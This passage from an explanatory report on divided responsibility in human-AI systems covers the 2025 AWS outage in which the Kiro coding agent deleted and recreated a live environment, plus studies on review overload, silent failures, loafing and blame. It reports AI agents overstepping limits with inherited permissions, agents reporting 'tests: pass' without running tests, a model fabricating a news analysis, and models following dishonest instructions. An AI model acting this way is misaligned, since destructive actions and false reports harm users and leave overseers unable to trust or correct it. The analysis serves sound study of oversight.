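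Divided responsibility may have helped cause the harm, because each reviewer could assume that someone had already checked the entries in an official database. That would be a clear case of diffusion before the event. But if commanders read the warnings and chose to override them, the division of labour explains less. The Pentagon's file should show which happened.

By late November 2026 the United States had published no explanation of the strike. The UN mission called for full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but the State Department dismissed its findings as not credible. The case shows an accountability gap but not a responsibility gap, because the duties were clear and somebody approved the target. No junior operator has taken the blame, but the Pentagon has yet to name anyone in the chain.

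## An AI coding agent and the Amazon cloud outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out servers and software over the internet. The outage did little harm, but it attracted wide attention in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent had been involved. Amazon blamed human error. As with the Minab strike, people disagreed about how much the software had contributed, but this time the company running the service had also made the AI agent and was selling it.

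Amazon had launched the agent, Kiro, in July 2025. Like a chatbot, a coding agent can suggest code for a programmer to copy, but it can also edit files and run commands itself.

### Two accounts of the outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the outage. Engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is roughly the servers and settings that a service runs on. Programmers often rebuild a broken test environment because that is quicker than repairing it, but customers can't use a live service until the new copy is running. Amazon has kept its review of the outage internal, so it is unclear what the original problem was and whether the engineers saw Kiro's plan before it went ahead. A senior AWS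 employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied with an unusually sharp public rebuttal. It attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It said that only one service, Cost Explorer, had stopped working, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's shorter version, "user error, not AI error". The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. After the outage it trained staff and required peer review for access to production systems, the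 live systems that customers use, explaining that it tries to learn from every incident, however small.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the company did not dispute that it happened.

Two months before the Cost Explorer outage, a 15-hour AWS failure disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and many other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its ordinary automation software for that failure, which caused far more trouble than the agent did.

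### How the agent got an engineer's permissions

Kiro could delete the environment because AWS treated its requests as if they came from the engineer using it. AWS checks each request against a role, which lists the permitted actions. Credentials on an engineer's computer show which role the engineer may use, and a coding agent the engineer starts on that computer can send requests with the same credentials. If the role permits deletion, AWS carries out a deletion request whether the engineer typed the command or the agent generated it.

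In a security guide for its customers, AWS warns about this arrangement. It explains that engineers often have broad permissions because companies rely on them to recognise a live system and think before deleting anything, whereas an agent with the same permissions "operates without that judgment at machine speed". AWS therefore advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, and to give it a narrower role than a person would get. In another guide, AWS ranks companies by how well they manage their agents. It puts those where agents and staff share roles at the lowest level, partly because their records don't clearly show whether a person or an agent took an action.

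The Decoder reports that a change like this normally needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved did not need it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that the engineer had wider permissions than lower-ranking employees. Amazon says the permissions were "broader than expected", which suggests that someone misconfigured the role rather than deliberately exempting it. Either way, Kiro inherited the engineer's ability to act without a second approval. If the engineer also let it work without intervening, nobody checked the change.

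In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. The agent no longer has to share a role with other programs, and its credentials expire within hours. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that the services that support the feature so far all host agents in the cloud. AWS's security guide describes Kiro as a tool that runs on developers' own machines, so the feature may not yet cover the setup that failed in 2025.

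### Whose error was it?

Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same outage. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment without a second engineer's approval. Companies were making mistakes with access controls long before AI agents existed. Mandatory peer review is also consistent with Amazon's claim of user error, since a company would introduce it after learning that one engineer could change a live system alone, although The Decoder sees a tension between that claim and the new safeguards.

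However, although a person could have done this, a person may have been less likely to. In its own guide, AWS accepts broad permissions for engineers because they usually hesitate before deleting something that customers are using. If agents hesitate less, the same misconfigured role is more dangerous when an agent uses it. Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes would be more convincing with figures. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to count the changes that agents and people each made to live systems, and how many in each group caused an outage.

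"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. The outage depended on several decisions, which probably belonged to different people.

| What made the outage possible | Who decided it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role had too many permissions | Whoever set up or approved the role | This was the cause |
| The change needed no second approval | Those in charge of access to live systems | Peer review is now mandatory |
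| Kiro could use the whole role | Those who let AI tools share staff permissions | The problem was access, not the AI's autonomy |
| Kiro went ahead without anyone stopping it | The engineer, using settings that Kiro's makers had designed | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Engineers used AI tools widely | Amazon's leadership | AI tools have not been shown to cause more mistakes |

Amazon's statement about the default settings may be accurate for one version of Kiro and misleading for another. Kiro's *Autopilot*, a manual page updated in May 2026, covers the version built into a code editor. By default, that version lets the agent run commands "without asking for approval at each step", though the page recommends a supervised mode for critical or sensitive code. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes another set of rules that applies on top of the editor's modes. In the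 command-line version, the agent must by default ask before doing anything except reading files, and Kiro's guidance says users should never turn off all of these approval requests in production. These pages describe the product some months after the outage, and Amazon has not said which version the engineer used or how it was configured.

Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked how many did. Gizmodo reports that the company steered them towards Kiro and away from competing tools that some preferred. The goal is only loosely connected with the outage, because it didn't require anyone to use an agent on a live system. But if a company pushes thousands of engineers to use an agent before restricting what the agent may do, some of them will eventually use it where it can do damage.

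*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its retail website in one week. Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. However, according to Fortune (2026), an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Someone may have removed it to correct a mistaken guess or to protect the company's AI products. The wiki incident looks more like diffusion before the event than the December outage does, because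 the engineer apparently relied on the tool, which relied on a page that nobody had kept up to date.

### The responsibility vacuum

Mandatory peer review restores the check by a second person, but it helps only if that person has time to understand the change. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that coding agents can make this impossible. Their paper appeared in January 2026, a month before the Financial Times story.

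They distinguish two things that a reviewer needs. Authority is the formal right to make a decision, which the organisation recognises whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. In their notation, *D* is the decision and *E* is any person or body:

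ResponsibilityVacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

So a vacuum can exist even if one person was allowed to approve the change and another understood it.

The rest of the argument is about speed. *G* is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and *H* is the number that people can properly check. As long as *G* ≤ *H*, reviewers can understand what they approve. Once *G* > τ*H*, they no longer can, and approve changes because automated tests have passed. The threshold τ depends on how difficult the decisions are, how skilled the reviewers are and what tools they have.

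Suppose four engineers each spend six hours a day on reviews, or 1,440 minutes in total. A careful review takes 30 minutes, so *H* is 48 changes a day. Even if they hurry, the engineers need at least 20 minutes to understand a change, so τ is 30/20, or 1.5, and the threshold is 72 changes a day.

| Changes per day (*G*) | *G*/*H* | Minutes per change | What the reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
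| 40 | 0.83 | 36 | Review each change carefully |
| 60 | 1.25 | 24 | Understand each change, but in a hurry |
| 72 | 1.5 | 20 | Barely understand each change |
| 240 | 5 | 6 | Check that the tests passed |

If agents raise output from 40 changes to 240, the company needs 20 reviewers instead of four to keep reviewing carefully. If it doesn't hire them, its records will still show a named engineer approving each change.

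Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more automated testing doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Tests can show that a program runs and passes the checks somebody wrote for it, but not that those checks were sufficient or that the change does what the company wanted. Busy reviewers look at the test results anyway, because reading them takes a second and reading the code takes half an hour. In one of the paper's schematic examples, a program accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran any tests. After a failure, the reviewer can cite test results that were based only on the agent's report, even if nobody understood the change.

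They see three possible solutions. A company can limit the number of changes to what people can check. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of for each change. Or it can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation, though they think the law is not ready for this.

The paper presents an argument and contains no data from any company. It maintains that the value of τ isn't needed. That is true of its narrow claim, because if the work can grow without limit and the time to review it can't, reviewers will at some point be unable to read everything. Only measurements could show how close real teams are to that point, which is the practical question.

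They also describe the loss of understanding as a sudden change that affects all decisions, which assumes that reviewers divide their time evenly. With 240 changes a day, the four engineers could carefully review the 48 riskiest and let the other 192 through on the tests. If most of those were trivial or easy to reverse, little would be lost. (The paper itself excludes decisions that are easy to reverse.)

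Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" above the threshold seems too strong. The reviewer's signature may mean very little, but the manager who decided to run enough agents for 240 changes a day had the authority to choose a lower number and could see that four people couldn't review that many. Commanders made a similar choice when they decided how many targets to strike in Iran. Thompson's argument about executives who did not foresee a particular mistake also applies to the manager.

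*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a company's account of its own product, describes a more careful division of work on one AWS team. The team's agent investigates alarms from the service that runs Kiro, and 96.9% of its actions only read data, so they can't break anything. One night it wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on duty read it and decided what to do. This leaves the risky step to a person, but the engineer relies on the agent's summary and can exercise real judgment only by checking the evidence behind it.

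The December outage is not a good example of a responsibility vacuum, because the engineer seems to have had both the authority and the capacity to stop Kiro but did not. Nothing suggests that the engineer was approving hundreds of changes, and an experienced person who had read the plan would probably have understood what deleting a live environment meant. The argument applies better to Amazon's remedy of peer review, because reviewers have less time for each change as the agents produce more of them.

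### What counts of failures show

Striking cases like the Kiro outage can't show how often failures start at interfaces. A systematic count could, but the existing counts of failures in agent systems cover narrow samples.

One of the most detailed studies is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), about a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends him the results as messages. Wu analysed 22 incidents from eight weeks in the spring of 2026. All were silent failures, in which something had gone wrong while every automatic indicator showed that the system was fine. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

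| What went wrong | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | 5% |
| The code made a false assumption about its surroundings | 4 | 18% |
| One part of the system hid an error or removed the information about its cause | 5 | 23% |
| A language model turned an error into a plausible false report | 4 | 18% |
| Someone skipped a step in setting up the software, or a diagnostic tool gave a false picture | 8 | 36% |

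In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news meant for the assistant's language model. The model generated an analysis from that page of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to Wu in a routine digest. Wu found that the failures that lasted longest were in the "seams" between components, which no test covered. The system had 4,286 tests of individual parts, but people discovered about 70% of the silent failures only by noticing something odd in the output.

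These figures support the idea that failures stay hidden at interfaces, at least in this system. They can't show that interfaces cause most failures, because Wu left out failures that were immediately obvious, such as ordinary crashes. The share of interface faults is 18% if only false assumptions about the surroundings count, but most of the 22 if every case where one part misled another counts. Wu classified the failures with Claude, an AI model that had helped him build the system, and without independent reviewers.

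The study also shows that an interface fault does not prove that responsibility was divided. Wu was the system's only human operator and was responsible for both sides of every interface, yet faults there still went unnoticed for weeks.

A larger study by Cemri and colleagues examined systems in which several language-model agents work together. According to Wu's summary, it collected more than 1,600 annotated records of such systems from seven software frameworks. Cemri and colleagues found 14 types of failure and sorted them into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Their annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Failures between agents are interface faults. But the records come from benchmark tasks, and if one developer wrote the instructions for two agents that misunderstand each other,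 that developer is responsible for both.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* that many agent failures happen because designers give a task to a part that can't do it reliably. In one example, an agent asks a database how many accounts match a query, and the database returns the first 100 rows and reports a total of 343. If the agent answers "100", the database has worked as designed, but the agent has used the result incorrectly. Zhang would have a simple program compare the agent's answer with the database's total instead of relying on the agent to notice the mistake. This is good engineering advice, but Zhang doesn't measure how common such failures are, and uses "responsibility" to mean a task assigned to software, not a duty that a person can neglect.

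None of this refutes Perrow's judgment that component failures are far more common than system accidents. To test the claim about responsibility, researchers would have to start by counting all failures, including the obvious ones. For each interface fault, they would have to find out who was supposed to check that interface, whether that person thought someone else was checking it, and whether a check would have prevented the harm. Company reviews of outages often contain this information, but companies keep most of them internal, as Amazon did with its review of the Kiro outage.

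### The four questions

According to Amazon, a component did fail, because the engineer's role granted more permissions than it should have. No public specification covers what Kiro should do when it finds a faulty environment, so there is no standard for judging its choice. Kiro acted within its permissions, so the outage resulted from both the faulty setting and the agent's use of the extra access it allowed. Correcting the setting would probably have prevented the outage.

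The engineer was responsible for supervising Kiro and could have interrupted it, but it is not known what the engineer saw before the deletion. Whoever set up the role controlled what Kiro could do, but probably did not know that an agent was about to use the role. Amazon's leadership had encouraged engineers to use the tool without necessarily knowing what permissions those engineers had.

Divided responsibility may have helped cause the outage, since the engineer left the decision to Kiro, while the people who granted broad permissions relied on engineers to be careful. But having too few people involved explains at least as much of the failure. A second approver would probably have questioned the deletion, so the main safeguard was to share the duty with one more person, as Uber had done in its test cars.

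Amazon gave the Financial Times a short explanation of the outage for the newspaper's original story and repeated it in the public rebuttal. It announced no compensation, which matters little if no customer complained. It named no individual, and no report mentions a penalty. By calling the outage "user error", Amazon blamed an engineer who may not have set up the faulty role, and came close to making that person a moral crumple zone. But it changed its rules for everyone with access to live systems, which suggests that it did not regard the outage as one person's mistake.

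## Experiments and measures of shared responsibility

In several of these cases, people disagree about how much a machine contributed to a decision that a person formally made. Experimenters can study this on a small scale by repeating a decision with one condition changed, which investigators can't do with a war or a plane crash. Some theorists have also tried to define shared responsibility precisely enough to calculate it.

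### How much of a decision is the person's?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on the outcome. The measure depends on how well an observer who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended could predict the final action. If the observer could always predict it, the person contributed nothing. The person's contribution is greater when the action is harder to predict from that information.

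The measure relies on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is before anyone observes it. For a choice *X* with possible values *x*, each with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The general formula is:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁…*Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action finally taken. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows all of this. When a person makes the final choice *X* after seeing a single recommendation *Y*, the formula becomes simpler:

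Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the two together. Suppose a program recommends paying half of all insurance claims and refusing the other half, and a reviewer follows it nine times out of ten:

| | Reviewer pays | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommends paying | 45% | 5% |
| Program recommends refusing | 5% | 45% |

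The reviewer pays half the claims, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, and *H*(*Y*) is also 1 bit. The four percentages in the table give *H*(*X*, *Y*) = 1.469 bits. The reviewer's share is therefore (1.469 − 1) / 1, or about 47%. It drops to 8% if the reviewer follows the program 99 times out of 100, and to zero if the reviewer always follows it.

The 47% score is much higher than the 10% of claims on which the reviewer overruled the program. The score measures how independent the reviewer's choices are from the program's, not how careful the reviewer is or how good the choices are. A reviewer who reads every file and always ends up agreeing with the program scores zero, while one who ignores the program and tosses a coin scores 100%.

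Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how much a rational operator of a weapon system would contribute. They measure the abilities of the operator and the machine by *d*′, a standard measure of how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of object apart. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine's *d*′ is more than double the operator's, and comes close to zero when it is more than triple. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may make the final decision and still hardly affect what happens. They also want courts to stop blaming operators who contributed little, which would reduce one kind of diffusion after the event.

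The model leaves out time, so it can't describe the last six seconds in Tempe. It also gives an average over many decisions, so an operator with an average share of 5% may have had full control on the one occasion that led to a death.

### What people did with a better machine

Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model with real behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They had 60 students in Tel Aviv play factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the "defective" ones, which were taller on average. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. The experimenters made the task easy for half the students and hard for the other half by changing how much the two sets of heights overlapped. Every student worked with both a good machine, which was right 87% of the time, and a poor one, which was right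 69% of the time. By eye alone, students were about as accurate as the good machine on the easy task and the poor machine on the hard one.

| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Student's own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

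The model predicted the right order, and three of its four predictions were within 13 percentage points. It was wrong about the poor inspectors with the good machine, who often overruled the light when they should have followed it almost every time. They did worse than the machine would have done alone, so the extra human responsibility in this experiment consisted largely of mistakes. A regulator who demanded a high human share of responsibility would have made the inspections less accurate.

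The students' ratings followed the same order as their measured shares, so they had a fair idea of how much they were contributing. But they were rating how much they had relied on the machine, not whether they would accept blame for an error. Someone can know that they contributed little and still feel answerable, or the reverse.

These students had the opposite problem from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, treats the two as extremes of the same problem. People may approve fluent, confident output without verifying it, or reject an accurate system after seeing it make a single mistake. Human oversight may therefore need more trust or less, depending on the people and the machine.

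### Gaps and diffusion as a matter of logic

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from what each party could have prevented. In their setting, parties act one after another, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented that outcome whatever the later parties did. In symbols, γ is a condition that is true when the outcome is acceptable, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the actions actually taken. Party *i* is responsible if:

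γ(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) is false, and ∃*t* ∀*s*′ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*s*′ₙ: γ(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *t*, *s*′ᵢ₊₁, …, *s*′ₙ) is true

The second part means that some action *t* by party *i* would have led to an acceptable outcome no matter what later parties chose. An arrangement has a responsibility gap if at least one possible bad outcome has no responsible party, and it has diffusion if at least one has two or more responsible parties.

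In one example of diffusion, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so each can blame the other. The paper's example of a gap is a clemency procedure for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner is spared only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused. If an innocent prisoner is executed after the board refuses, neither is responsible under the definition.

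The examples show why it is hard to remove gaps and diffusion at once. If either party can prevent the harm, both are responsible when it happens, but if preventing it takes both, possibly neither is. Setting the order in which the parties act can help. In another of the paper's examples, a woman and two men each choose a red, white or blue costume, and their dance team is disqualified unless the woman matches at least one of the men. If they choose without consulting one another, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If the woman chooses first, either man can match her, which replaces the gap with diffusion. If she chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, and both problems disappear. But when two parties act at the same time and each could have prevented the harm, no order removes the diffusion.

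Jiang and Naumov also prove how hard it is to check an arrangement for these faults. They assume that a compact logical formula describes the arrangement, as one might for a system with many parties. Checking for diffusion is then Π₂-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. Checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, one level harder, but checking that an arrangement has neither fault is only Π₂-complete. Jiang and Naumov conclude that nobody can find good designs just by trying many and testing each one. This matters for large automated systems, but a hospital with three people in a chain of approval can write out every combination in a table.

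A greater limitation is that the definition depends only on power, not on knowledge, time or pressure. At naviHealth, the coordinator could have extended a patient's stay and the medical director could have approved it, so both would be responsible for a wrongful denial. The managers who set the target would not be responsible, because no target could guarantee the right decision. A company could also satisfy the definition by placing one overworked reviewer with a veto at the end of every process. That would remove the gap and the diffusion on paper, but it would put the reviewer in a moral crumple zone.

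### Inspecting after a robot

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group than when working alone. Like the bystanders in Darley and Latané's experiments, people who loaf leave something to others, but they have agreed to do the job. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also loaf when the other worker is a robot.

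The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the experimenters could record where each person looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's inspection was staged. The marks showed every defect in the first three quarters of the session, but missed five of 24 in the last quarter.

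People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. The effect size was *r* = 0.29, where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The sample was also small, so the result needs to be replicated.

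The two groups did not differ in how much of each board they uncovered, how long they searched or how responsible they said they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group looked at the boards without taking in what they saw. If so, a company could not detect the problem by recording how long its reviewers spend on each case. Such records might otherwise help show whether doctors or targeting officers really check what software gives them.

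This is evidence about diffusion of responsibility before the event, but it doesn't show that a divided duty caused the lapse. The robot group had also just watched a machine get 72 defects right in a row, so they had reason to relax even if each inspector felt solely responsible. The red marks may also have drawn their eyes away from other parts of the board. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a robot with a poor record, or one whose marks the inspectors could not see.

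In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and its less attentive partners added 3.3, for a total of about 22. People working alone found about 19. The robot's help more than made up for its partners' reduced attention, at least with a robot this reliable.

Other experiments on effort give mixed results:

- *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier study in which people filled gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot. Their output did not differ, although those with the robot tended to report the least effort.
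- *Idle Minds* (2025) reports a series of experiments in which the effect of AI on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge.
- In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), an experiment on group discussions with an AI, some participants reported less loafing when the interface used a "roundtable" layout than when it used a "peripheral" or "breakout" one. Those with more flexible preferences reported no difference.
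- *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found the reverse of loafing. People who steered with an AI teammate moved their controls more often than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human would. The extra movements disrupted coordination, and the teams performed worse.

People who share work with a machine may therefore do too little or too much. The steering task required constant action and gave immediate feedback, while the inspectors got no such feedback and their attention could lapse without their noticing. The situation of Uber's operator in Tempe was much more like the inspectors'.

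### Whether another checker helps

The political scientist Scott Sagan explains why he doubts the value of backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. He argues that adding guards can make a site less secure in three ways. A new guard might be a thief's accomplice. Guards may also make less effort because they expect others to respond. And managers who believe a site is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

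*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates the expected benefit of adding inspectors before testing it. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work independently should find 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and three should find 97.3%. By the same arithmetic, two inspectors would do worse than one, as Sagan argues can happen, only if each found less than 1 − √0.3, or about 45%, of the faults. That is a large drop from 70%, so ordinary laziness is more likely to reduce the benefit of a second inspector than to make adding one harmful.

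The calculation assumes that the inspectors are independent, but the people who reviewed the Minab target may not have been, since they could all have relied on the same outdated entry.

Cymek's own experiments simulated breast-cancer screening. In each of the two, about 20 people searched images alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. People in pairs searched longer and found more targets than those working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and searched for a significantly shorter time. But they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still outperformed people working alone.

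Her review of earlier work includes less encouraging results. In one study, people who proofread a document after someone else spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been careless. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring an automated system at the same time reduced their checks so much that together they checked no more than one person alone. Two aviation studies also found that crews of two noticed no more autopilot failures than single pilots.

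On this evidence, Sagan's warning about slackening applies mainly when checkers can see that someone reliable has already done the work, or when they all watch the same machine at once. Hiding the first result from the second checker seems to help, but it also leads to more false alarms. This is hard to do with many AI tools, because companies usually buy them so that people can start from the machine's answer.

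The experiments provide little evidence about Sagan's third danger, because none of the student inspectors managed a factory. The misplaced trust in the airspeed procedure before the crash of flight 447 is better evidence for it.

### Letting the machine cheat

An agent can also make it easier to do wrong on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies, mostly with games in which people could gain money by lying. In the main game, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

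Other participants had to let a machine report their die rolls. Some wrote explicit rules for it, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", and about three quarters of them stayed honest. Others only set a goal by moving a dial between accuracy and profit, and no more than 16% of them asked for full accuracy. A person who turns the dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Adding warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

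These results concern what happens before a harm, but the mechanism differs from the one in the bystander experiments. Participants gave a vague order and let the machine work out the dishonest part, rather than waiting for someone else to act. Managers can protect themselves in a similar way by setting staff a numerical target and never asking how they meet it. The stakes in these games were small and the victims anonymous, so the percentages are not estimates of fraud rates in real firms. The large difference between the two ways of giving orders is more informative.

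### Who gets the blame

Studies of blame examine how people divide responsibility after something has gone wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a worker more responsible when the worker's partner was an AI system than when it was another person. In four studies with about 1,800 participants in all, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The story described a harm, such as discrimination against applicants, but did not reveal which of the two had caused it. Participants then rated the employee's responsibility on a 100-point scale. In some versions they imagined being the employee, which gave them a reason to shift blame to the AI.

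| Study | Employee | Responsibility, AI partner | Responsibility, human partner | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and 0.5 counts as medium. In the fourth study, people still judged themselves eight to ten points more leniently than others, but they assigned the human a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. The researchers attributed this to the belief that an AI has less freedom to act than a person. They did not register their predictions in advance.

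The result resembles a moral crumple zone but doesn't prove that people blame unfairly. They may reasonably assume that a human has more choice than an AI partner working within limits set by others. The blame would be unfair if participants had known that the employee could not have checked or overruled the AI, but the stories didn't specify whether the employee could.

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real cases in which a program had rated whether an American defendant was safe to release on bail. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same bad decision or advice, but assigned the human more of the duties that apply beforehand, such as protecting the defendant's rights. The equal blame is compatible with the findings of Nyilasy and colleagues, who asked how people divide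 responsibility within a team, because Lima and colleagues compared an AI with a human in the same job. A machine can receive as much blame as a person when judged alone, and less when judged alongside one.

Research on cars supports this reading. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. People blamed the machine less than the human when both had made errors, but when only one had, they blamed that one more. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with makers of faulty systems. The Key Largo jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the fault, but it had heard weeks of evidence, and his conduct may have justified that split.

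An AI can also make a professional look more at fault. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Their reaction is understandable in a single case, but it could encourage automation bias. Radiologists may learn to follow every alarm because wrongly overruling the AI carries a greater legal risk than wrongly following it.

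### Making people answer for their checks

People who relax because nobody will ask about their part in the work should be more careful if they are told that someone will. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They counted errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid although better information contradicts it. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who did not. Holding people accountable for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit.

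That last finding matters because workplaces often hold people accountable for the wrong thing. If the allegations against naviHealth are true, the company held its coordinators accountable for departing from the algorithm's estimates, which would reward the errors of commission that accountability is meant to prevent.

*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in human AI teams* reports a later experiment in which 239 people worked on decisions from criminal justice, and an outside person approved some participants' work. This and other ways of making decisions more visible usually did not change accuracy. But when the machine was wrong, people who saw only an explanation of its output were better at overruling it, while those whom the experimenters had induced to loaf did badly. Ahmed and colleagues report, though, that long explanations can overload people and make them check less.

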